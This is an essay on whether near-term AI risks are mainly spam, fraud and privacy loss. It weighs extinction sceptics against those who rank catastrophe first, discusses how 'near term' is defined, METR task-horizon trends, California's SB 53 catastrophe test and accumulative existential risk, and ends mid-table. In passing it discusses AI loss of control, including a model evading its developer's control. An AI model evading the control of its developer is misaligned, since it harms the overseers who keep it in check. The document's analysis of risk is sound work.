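# Are near-term AI risks mainly spam, fraud and privacy loss? The evidence, and how the choice of period decides the answer

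## The claim, who makes it and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and researchers disagree about which of its dangers to deal with first. One common view is that the AI risks worth acting on now are spam, fraud and loss of privacy, and that an AI catastrophe is far off or science fiction. The dispute intensified after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and prominent researchers began to warn of human extinction. It intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

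RealClearBooks' *AI Will Make Spam Worse* (2023) makes an early version of the claim. It dismisses "AI doomer alarmism" and turns to "the risks we all know are there", meaning more and better spam, phishing and disinformation. Radboud Recharge's *Artificial intelligence there are problems we need to address right now*, from a Dutch university, says there is no real risk that AI will wipe out humanity and gives loss of privacy as its first example of a real risk.

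### Three claims in one

"Near-term AI risks are mainly spam, fraud and privacy loss" packs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Composition: most of the harm AI does today is spam, fraud and privacy loss.
2. Forecast: nothing catastrophic will happen within the period that matters.
3. Priority: money, law and research should therefore go to the everyday harms first.

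The composition claim can be true even when the forecast is false. Suppose scams and junk messages make up nine-tenths of the damage AI does in a country this year, and in the third year a small group uses an AI model to design a virus that kills a million people. The country would have done better to prepare for the virus, even though the composition claim was true.

If no catastrophe comes for twenty years, but software that wrongly refuses people jobs, tenancies and benefits causes most of the damage, then the forecast is true and the composition claim is false. A government that dealt with scams first would have chosen the wrong priority.

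Or suppose that the wrongful refusals cause most of the harm and the virus is coming, but nobody knows how to reduce either danger. Suppose also that a cheap check on bank transfers would stop half the scams. Then scams should come first, even though the composition claim and the forecast are both false.

The inference in the priority claim is weak for another reason. Priority depends on how likely a sensible person would have thought the harm beforehand, how large the loss would be, and the cost and effect of a safeguard. A house may have been worth insuring even if it doesn't burn down in ten years. The forecast also doesn't specify its period, and "near term" can mean anything from this year to the next few decades.

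### Harm, risk and the everyday trio

Harm is someone's loss of money, health, liberty, time or standing. Risk is possible future harm, so it has both a size and a probability. The composition claim is about harm and the forecast is about risk, so anyone who infers the forecast from the composition claim assumes that the coming years will resemble past ones. The composition claim also depends on the unit used to measure harm. Spam looks largest in a count of messages, and fraud looks largest in a count of dollars. Neither count includes a prisoner whom a faulty program keeps from parole.

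Spam is unsolicited or worthless content sent or published in bulk. Fraud is deception that takes money, goods or credentials from a victim. Spam need not involve fraud, as with a website full of machine-written filler, and fraud can target one person, as when a caller uses a grandson's cloned voice to get money from his grandparent. Phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get a password or payment, is attempted fraud and often also spam.

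AI may erode that boundary. A spear phisher studies one victim, then writes to them posing as their boss, bank or friend. This takes a human hours or days, so it is profitable only against rich targets. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer security researcher Carlini (2025) expects language models to research every victim at a tiny fraction of the cost and to keep up long conversations with them. Tailored fraud would then be as common as spam.

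Privacy loss is the exposure, inference or collection of personal information against a person's reasonable expectations. This may include a company gathering personal data from the web to train a chatbot, or a government tracking dissidents with facial recognition. But critics of state surveillance mostly fear what the state does next, such as arrest, deportation or intimidation. If "privacy loss" includes those actions, the composition claim is easier to defend, but it no longer describes small everyday harms.

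### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance that one event, or one connected chain of events, causes mass death or very large damage. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because it would leave humanity's long-run prospects largely intact. Much of the dispute arises when people deny existential risk and others quote them as if they had denied catastrophic risk too.

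California has put numbers on the word. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion. Either toll must come from "a single incident". The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

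- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, shortens the test in its synopsis to "more than 50 deaths" or $1 billion in damage, leaving out the injuries that also count. It also lists an exclusion for falls in the value of shares. The casualty threshold is low for a legal one, since a bad train crash would reach it. Human extinction would involve roughly 100 million times as many people.

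Fraud can qualify in principle, because the statute's "theft" includes theft by false pretense (getting property by lying). Most fraud still falls outside the definition because the loss must come from a "single incident". Suppose scammers with AI tools take $400 each from five million people in a year. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but none of it counts because each theft is a separate incident. A recurring harm, one that comes as many separate losses year after year, cannot meet the test however large its yearly total.

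One case is doubtful because the statute does not define "incident" by itself. A lawyer might argue that one model running one unsupervised campaign against a million people is a single incident. That argument would not cover thousands of gangs running their own scams, or the harm that Carlini finds entirely plausible from unreliable AI systems in ordinary use, which is a billion dollars spread over a few hundred million people.

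### The sceptics of extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely" and should not be a global priority. When one species has driven another extinct, they argued, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or the other's habitat, and none of these fits AI as it stands. AI depends on people for power, chips and cables, so a superintelligence (a system generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task) would have reason to keep humanity alive. It would stop needing people only if the economy were fully automated, from mines to chip factories. They argued that each step towards such an economy, or towards autonomous weapons of mass destruction, would give humans a chance to see the danger and intervene.

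The checkpoints help only if somebody monitors them and has the power to intervene, and that is already work on catastrophic risk. The essay accepts some of this, since it supports continued research on low-probability extinction events, though at a lower priority. It also grants that people misusing ordinary AI, or a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons, could kill millions. It therefore supports the forecast claim for extinction but weakens it for catastrophe.

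Today's sceptics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but he has never seen a careful account of how it would then kill every human. Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and AI entrepreneur, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk", about as pressing as aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan has also argued that something like artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) may already exist, so people can doubt that AI will cause extinction without doubting what the systems can do.

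Others reject predictions of an AI apocalypse but still expect harms much worse than spam. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm warn that governments, non-state groups and criminals could do "terrible damage" with AI that has no will of its own. Their approach partly resembles that of another essay. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread at the pace of earlier inventions. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the extinction risk exaggerated but takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. An agent here is an AI system that takes many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to reach a goal.

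### Present harms that are not spam

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, accepts that both near and distant risks exist and chooses to work on the near ones. Its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, therefore makes a version of the priority claim without the forecast. The paper criticizes longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Müller and Spielkamp argue that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by the lives of endless future generations, the result far outweighs any harm to people now living, and that the calculation leaves out rights such as dignity because nobody can quantify them. Richards and colleagues had earlier made a related objection using Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is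 still infinite.

This objection works against arguments that rely on a tiny probability and an astronomical stake, but it does little against someone who thinks the chance is 10% within ten years. A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 800 million, even without counting future people. Müller and Spielkamp answer that figures like 10% are personal judgements about an event without precedent and should not be given the same authority as observed frequencies. That is a fair warning about precision, but it applies just as much to a confident "extremely unlikely".

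The people who say "look at the present" also differ over what they see there.

| Who | Harms they put forward |
|---|---|
| RealClearBooks | Spam, phishing, disinformation |
| Radboud Recharge | Loss of privacy, through mass collection of data |
| Richards and colleagues | Surveillance, manipulation, lost work, biased models, concentrated wealth and power |
| Müller and Spielkamp | Discrimination, conditions of workers who train AI, data centres, election misinformation |

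In The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, the threat is war. Its main example is Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, drew up kill lists for the Israeli army in Gaza. In the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, Simon Coghlan and Shaanan Cohney describe an "AI Ethics" camp, opposed to the "AI Safety" camp, that cares about immediate matters such as social justice. Spam hardly features in these accounts. Anyone who quotes these writers to show that AI risk is mostly spam and scams uses their doubts about extinction but leaves out the harms they were worried about.

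### Those who worry about the whole range

Some writers link present harm to catastrophe rather than choosing between them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, note that research on AI's social effects and research on existential risk developed separately, and they suggest that present-day AI might itself raise the chance of an existential disaster. Müller and Spielkamp sketch one such path: rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. They acknowledge that the argument needs empirical work.

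In 2019 Carlini represented Google at an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2, an early language model, and went there to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. But by March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, he was worried about nearly every risk from AI, and he ranked the risks by how capable models would have to be to cause them. He thought phishing at scale needed models not much better than those of the day, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment quite a bit better ones. Even so, he saw at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened. He thought bioweapons built by individuals with AI help would require the most capable models, as would what he calls Doom, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's autonomy.

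He thinks doom is strictly less likely than the other harms and would come strictly after them. He concludes that policies against the nearer harms are among the best preparation for doom, since governments could extend them. He says this would fail if only days or weeks separate the first generally capable model from a superhuman one, because nobody would have time to learn from the smaller disasters. Even with years to spare, courts and parliaments may move too slowly. The ordering looks sound for an AI that seizes control, since that would require great ability, but less sound for a bioweapon, which one person with a helpful model could make before AI causes mass unemployment.

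### Those who put catastrophe first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The statement includes no probability or date, and it does not rank extinction above present harms.

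Supporters of that view have since given probabilities. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon in September 2026 and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20%. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he argues that each generation of models has outperformed the last and that nobody has a good argument for progress stopping just short of human ability. That is a strong reply to people who expected the technology to stall, but it does not answer Kaplan, who grants that AI can reach human ability and doubts that it will cause extinction.

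Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was one of the 2023 signatories, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists it as a call to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another signatory, still lists cybercrime and lost jobs as dangers alongside an AI takeover, according to Coghlan and Cohney of the University of Melbourne. They report that he puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Yet on 9 September 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure of 10% in ten years was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. At a steady yearly risk, that figure comes to about 27% in thirty years, which is above Hinton's range. Either Hinton has grown more worried, or he expects most of the danger early, or he was being polite about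 Hubinger's estimate.

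## What "near term" can mean

Hubinger's warning covers ten years, Hinton's covers thirty, and Coxon's runs to the end of the decade. Someone who replies that near-term risks should come first may think all three dates are wrong, or may accept the dates but want researchers to study the AI that already exists.

### Presentists and futurists

The phrase "near term" comes from a dispute among AI researchers that began well before ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished presentists, who want attention to go to existing AI and its immediate successors, from futurists, who want it to go to AI that could transform the world. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, traced the split to the field's early years, when I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think like humans before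 long. When this did not happen, most researchers turned to narrow, practical problems, and many came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived that talk in 2014. Two years later Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called such worries a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms already cause.

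Dates explain little of this. According to Baum, some futurists want to build general intelligence for its own sake, while others are longtermists, who value every life equally, whatever century it falls in. Presentists prefer systems they can test, and find that politicians and the public would rather hear about current problems. Baum finds it ironic that the belief in equality that makes racial bias in sentencing wrong also leads some futurists to neglect that bias, because far more people may live in the future than live now.

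Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people focused on near-term concerns and people focused on long-term ones had more in common than they thought. They said that rules and collaborations begun now could shape later outcomes, and that people working on present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting. They classed privacy and algorithmic bias as short-term concerns, meaning immediate or imminent challenges, and "less certain" concerns such as AI with broad superhuman abilities as long-term. But these labels aren't opposites, because "immediate" describes timing and "less certain" describes how much anyone knows.

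### Four dimensions in two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions of this kind and sorted them in a table. They found that writers used the same pair of words for four different contrasts:

- Capabilities: current AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: effects on society now, or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: effects that researchers understand fairly well, or speculative ones.
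- Extremity: effects of every size, or mainly very large ones.

Some authors defined "near-term" by one criterion and "long-term" by another. In a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. By those definitions, a scam that costs victims money today and will cost them far more once models improve is both near-term and long-term, and a leak in 2040 from a database that today's software compiled is neither.

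For extremity, Prunkl and Whittlestone give a quotation only for the long term, from Edward Parson and colleagues, who wrote of existential risks from extreme advances in AI. None of the definitions in the table requires near-term risks to be small, so people who say that near-term risks are mainly spam, fraud and privacy loss have added that condition themselves.

Capabilities and impacts concern time, since systems exist and their effects occur at particular dates, but certainty and extremity do not. If a government keeps fingerprints for fifty years, it will almost certainly still hold today's prints in the 2070s, so a distant effect can be easy to predict. A false missile alarm tonight could start a nuclear war, which would be immediate and extreme but very hard to predict.

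Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore treat certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a topic. These motives often conflict, because studying the largest possible harms usually requires some speculation, and they suspect that this conflict causes much of the hostility between the camps. Their example of the preference for certainty is the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he doesn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he doesn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody can work productively on that problem when nobody has set foot there. This is an argument about tractability, though people often repeat it as a remark about time.

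Moral views also affect which AI risks people study. Someone who believes the worst off should come first will probably study AI and social justice, whatever they think about AI timelines.

### Etzioni against Bostrom

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed his colleagues, reported that they did not expect superintelligence any time soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. He treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had not addressed why Bostrom's book was influential. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Dafoe was a research associate, they also criticized the survey's design and compared its results with the similar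 results of an earlier survey Bostrom had helped to run. Etzioni answered constructively and apologized.

So the experts on both sides gave much the same dates. Bostrom thought superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came and that preparation should start early, so his argument did not depend on its being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange as a disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom over how important and how tractable it was to work on the danger now. Knowing the exact arrival date would not have settled most of that disagreement.

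A cut-off like Etzioni's also rules out fewer warnings as time passes. His 25 years run to 2041 and Hubinger's ten years end in 2036, so anyone who still held to the cut-off could no longer dismiss Hubinger's warning as too distant. They would now have to take it seriously or dispute his probability.

### Four ways to fix the term

In a later paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum listed six ways to separate the near term from the long term: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. He chose a mixture, defining near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers are building along a clear path to deployment, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. In arguments about which risks to deal with first, people usually mean one of four things by "near term".

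A risk can be near-term in the sense that the event may happen before a stated date. The World Economic Forum's yearly survey of global risks, for instance, covers the next two years and the next ten. Anyone can check afterwards whether the event happened by the date, but the choice of date is arbitrary.

A risk can also be near-term by capability, meaning that systems that exist now, or soon will, can cause it. Engineers find this definition useful because it helps them decide what to test. But it also means that the list of near-term risks grows with each new model.

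Other people define "near term" by when the harm occurs. Theft from a bank account harms the victim the same day, but a photograph that a company adds to a face-recognition database may harm nobody until a different government gains access to it twenty years later.

The last meaning depends on lead time, the years between starting a safeguard and its taking effect. In this sense, a risk is near-term if the harm might arrive before a safeguard started today takes effect. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gives a reason to take lead time seriously, known as the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict before it matures, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. For example, people acknowledged algorithmic bias as a serious problem only after journalists had exposed racial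 bias in a program that rated prisoners for parole. A society can still correct a rating formula after such a scandal, but it may not get the chance to correct a larger problem.

The table applies the four meanings to five risks, with a calendar window of five years.

| Risk | By calendar (before October 2031) | By capability of existing systems | By when the consequences fall | By when one must act |
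|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Near | Near | Near: people lose time at once | Now, though a late filter still stops later spam |
| Permanent face database | Near | Near | Near and far: misuse may come decades later | Now, before the collection, because nobody can change their face |
| Agent breaking into a company | Near | Near | Mostly near: days to months | Now, though firms can repair much of the damage |
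| AI-assisted pandemic | Disputed | Disputed: it depends how much present models help | Months to years after the release | Now, because vaccine capacity takes years to build |
| Loss of control of a much more capable system | Disputed | Far, by definition | Far: the loss may be permanent | Now, if the research could take longer than the system |

Spam is near in every column, which may be why people readily think of it as the typical near-term risk. Loss of control is clearly far in the capability column because, as described, it involves a system that nobody has built. The last column has "now" in every row, so lead time can't be used to rank the five risks without also considering the harm caused by delay. A country that waits a year to adopt a spam filter gets one more year of spam, but waiting a year to regulate face databases may leave it with one permanently.

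Baum hoped that a middle period would interest both camps, an idea he called the medium-term AI hypothesis. One of his examples was autonomous weapons. Existing AI could not tell enemy soldiers from civilians well enough, but medium-term AI might, so presentists who care about such weapons would have reason to look ahead. Futurists would care because people will design human-level AI during the medium term. He admitted that the period might instead be a "dead zone", too obscure for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. The Cambridge essay also recommends studying the effects of current trends over the next 5 to 15 years, which it calls a "sweet spot". Prunkl and Whittlestone, writing in 2020, gave five to ten years ahead as their example of the medium term. We are now in that period, which began in 2025.

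### How fast progress separates the calendar from capability

While AI improved slowly, the calendar and capability meanings gave similar answers, because AI far beyond existing systems was also decades away. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argued that this had changed and proposed abandoning the terms "near-term" and "long-term". He noted that as late as 2021, researchers tended to measure the time to the critical breakthrough in decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which he considered the most ambitious of that period, gave a median estimate of thirty years. By 2024 many estimates were under ten years. He thought it confusing to call an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

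Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, also observed that the estimates seem to get shorter closer to San Francisco. People near the laboratories may know more than others, or they may have made each other more enthusiastic, so their opinions are weak evidence about the date.

Measurements of the models themselves are better evidence. METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's task horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March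 2026. Sixteen hours is about 270 times the horizon of GPT-4, released three years earlier.

Estimates of the pace differ. *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which the model must succeed 80% of the time. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027 and a working year in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach them in early 2028 and spring 2030.

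These dates are extrapolations rather than predictions, because the trend may change. A model that can do week-long tasks by this measure still fails at half of them. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks contains too few long ones. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, that delays each date by no more than about six weeks. A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks come mostly from software and related technical work. A model that can write a month's worth of code may still be poor at running a company or deceiving a government, so a long horizon alone doesn't make a model able to cause a catastrophe.

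Even so, under the slower of the two projections, AI would be doing a year's technical work before October 2031. Such a system would be "much more advanced than today's", so its dangers count as long-term if the term refers to capability, but near-term if it means within five years. A politician who hears that "loss of control is a long-term risk" is likely to take "long-term" as a length of time and conclude that there are decades to prepare.

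The two meanings also differ in the other direction, when current AI stays in use for decades. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum imagines the US Air Force fitting current AI to the B-52H, a 1960s bomber that the Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s. The idea is plausible, because in 2016 some American nuclear weapon systems still used eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. By his definition, the bomber would carry near-term AI for more than thirty years.

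Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think Baum's terms are still useful if writers define them precisely. That works in a technical paper, where the definition is close by. Häggström's advice is safer for newspaper headlines and parliamentary debates, where the terms appear without definitions.

### A 1% chance within ten years

Loss of control can count as a near-term risk even if the fast projections are wrong. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) reaches that conclusion from a much smaller probability. He assumes that superintelligence is possible in principle and that humanity will build it sooner or later. He argues that we cannot be confident this is more than a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He also argues that we cannot be confident humanity would long survive it, and that humans might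 lose power gradually even if AI advances without a sudden jump. He concludes that even a 1% chance of somebody building a technology within a decade that we cannot be confident of surviving is a credible near-term risk and warrants urgent research and precautions.

Chappell's 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, and the chance of catastrophe must be smaller. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within the decade and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then one in a thousand, an expected loss of eight million lives, which is still enough to justify a good deal of research. Chappell meant only to answer people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all, and he left open what the precautions should be.

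In the fullest reply below the essay, a commenter called fergusq argued that we should begin with a prior, the probability we assign before looking at the specific evidence. Superintelligence might appear in any of a great many future decades, so he put the prior for any one of them far below 1%. Evidence could raise it, but he saw almost none. He argued that current language models cannot work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, so their progress does not lead towards general intelligence. He also pointed to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do. A century passed before engineers built ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer.

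Chappell answered that superintelligence is far more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade picked at random. Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have been 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle, which would still have left the 1% chance he asks for.

David Mathers, another participant, made a rough estimate. If superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving within a century, spreading that chance evenly gives each decade 2.5%. Reducing the next decade's share to a fifth of that leaves 0.5%, which he still thought was worth worrying about. He conceded that 25% might be much too high.

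The disagreement is about whether today's methods are relevant to superintelligence. Suppose the chance for the next decade is 0.1% if they are irrelevant and 10% if they are relevant. Someone who is 90% sure they are irrelevant should then put the overall chance at about 1.1% (nine-tenths of 0.1% plus one-tenth of 10%). To stay well below 1% on these figures, fergusq would need to be nearer 99% sure, which is a lot of confidence on a question that divides well-informed people. He refused to give weight to other people's opinions without seeing their arguments. Mathers replied that anyone who knows their own judgement is fallible should give those opinions some weight.

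Another participant, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that such numbers are unfalsifiable. If the decade passes without superintelligence, the person who said 0.002% and the person who said 60% can both claim they were right. The objection is correct for a single forecast, but it applies equally to the very low numbers, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

Fergusq also argued that companies, universities and governments already spend heavily on AI safety, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. This objection, which is also Ng's point about Mars, applies even if Chappell's 1% is correct, and changing the time window doesn't resolve it. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

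### Present systems with distant effects

Arguments about the arrival of superintelligence leave out the harm that existing AI may do to the distant future. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect this harm because the usual labels pair current systems with immediate effects. They asked whether biased algorithms might entrench inequality, and whether software that relies on large amounts of data is changing people's expectations of privacy. It is unclear how long such effects must last to count as long-term. A prejudice that survives for forty years is a grave injustice, but a longtermist may be thinking of damage that lasts for thousands of years.

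Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mean permanent damage. Their central idea, which they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, is the existential risk factor: a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens our response to one, without being a catastrophe in itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, since it might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several ways in which AI without human-level ability could act as such a factor:

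- Social media companies use AI to promote content that provokes anger. Falsehoods spread, people stop trusting their governments, and in the next pandemic they ignore advice on quarantine and vaccines.
- States race each other to develop AI. The rivalry raises the chance of a nuclear first strike and tempts developers to cut corners on safety, which matters most if they are building AGI.
- Governments buy surveillance systems faster than lawmakers can restrain them, and one repressive regime becomes impossible to remove. Ord's definition counts this as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

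The surveillance path begins with privacy loss, so even someone who worries only about the far future has a reason to care about face databases today. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map possible causes without estimating how likely they are, and each path has several steps. If a path has four steps and each has a one-in-five chance of following from the last, the whole path has a chance of about one in six hundred. Their work shows that near-term AI could contribute to existential risk, but not that present AI contributes much to it.

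Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that the smaller harms could together cause the catastrophe. She distinguishes this accumulative risk from decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. In the accumulative case, many less severe disruptions weaken society until an event that a healthier society could have survived sets off an irreversible collapse. She takes the mechanism from the study of complex systems such as power grids and financial markets, where a local failure strains neighbouring parts and feedback amplifies the damage. With each new shock the system is less able to correct itself, until it passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

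She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and surveillance is nearly universal. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. People who no longer believe official information riot and obstruct the repairs, AI errors spread through hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

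Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. Tighter connection explains why a shock spreads quickly and widely, but not why recovery would be impossible. COVID-19 is poor evidence that it would be, since economies and supply chains largely recovered within a few years.

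She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity makes the model more realistic, and that regulators could watch for warning signs much as financial supervisors watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she does not set the critical thresholds or run the simulations that would test the idea, leaving both for later work. Until that work is done, a regulator cannot tell whether a given year's harms have brought society closer to collapse or merely made life worse.

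Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes two large harms. An attack blacks out three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, and by 2040 small laboratories are using AI to make deadlier pathogens. It is therefore hard to say how much of the final collapse comes from these two harms and how much from the accumulated smaller ones. She allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the build-up leads to a catastrophe that is not existential. This version is easier to believe, because a distrustful and impoverished country would cope worse with a blackout.

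Neither version makes spam the main danger. In an accumulative risk, a harm matters to the extent that it weakens the institutions people rely on in a crisis, and a million junk emails may weaken them less than one convincing fake broadcast during an emergency. The hypothesis does change what falls within the near term. Under California's "single incident" test, the blackout could count as a catastrophe, but the earlier years of identity theft and false news would not, even if they were the reason the country never recovered.

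### A definition that people can check

Anyone who describes a near-term AI risk has to specify an event, its minimum severity, its minimum probability, and the start and end dates of the period in which it could happen. An invented example is: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, there is a 2% chance that somebody uses an AI model to help create a pathogen that kills at least a million people." Readers may think that 2% is far too high or too low, but they know what they are disagreeing about, and in 2032 they will know whether the event happened.

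A forecast of a recurring harm can take the same form if it gives a total for the period: "Between the same two dates, there is a 90% chance that fraudsters using AI take at least $50 billion from Americans." The numbers are again invented. Because the two forecasts cover the same period, a government can compare them. It would still need to know how long each safeguard takes to put in place, since one that takes eight years is no use against a harm that arrives in five.

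Hubinger's warning includes almost all of this. Chappell gives a window and a probability for the arrival of superintelligence, but no probability for the harm that might follow. The claim that "near-term AI risks are mainly spam, fraud and privacy loss" has no end date, severity or probability.

The forecast that nothing catastrophic will happen "within the period that matters" can be rewritten in the same way. One version is that the chance of a single AI incident killing more than fifty people between January 2027 and the end of 2028 is below 1%. Another is the same but runs to the end of 2046. A person can consistently accept the two-year version and reject the twenty-year one.

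## Incident records, crime statistics and measurements of spam

The composition claim is that most of the harm AI does today is spam, fraud and privacy loss. Checking it requires a good count rather than a forecast. Researchers and officials have counted AI incidents, complaints to the authorities and malicious emails. Their counts differ widely, mainly because each leaves out most of what the others include.

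### Incident databases

An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, has collected reports of such events since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, puts the database's total for 2025 at 362 incidents, up from 233 in 2024. The total stayed below 100 a year until 2022.

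The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a bigger collection and uses software to search the news in many languages. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

Both series are rising steeply, but some of the rise may reflect more reporting about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a business survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. That would fit a real increase among firms that already had trouble with AI, without much spread to others.

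The totals don't show what kinds of harm the incidents involve. The most useful source for that is *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), in which an editor of the AI Incident Database sorted the 148 records added from May to July 2026 into ten groups.

| Group | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
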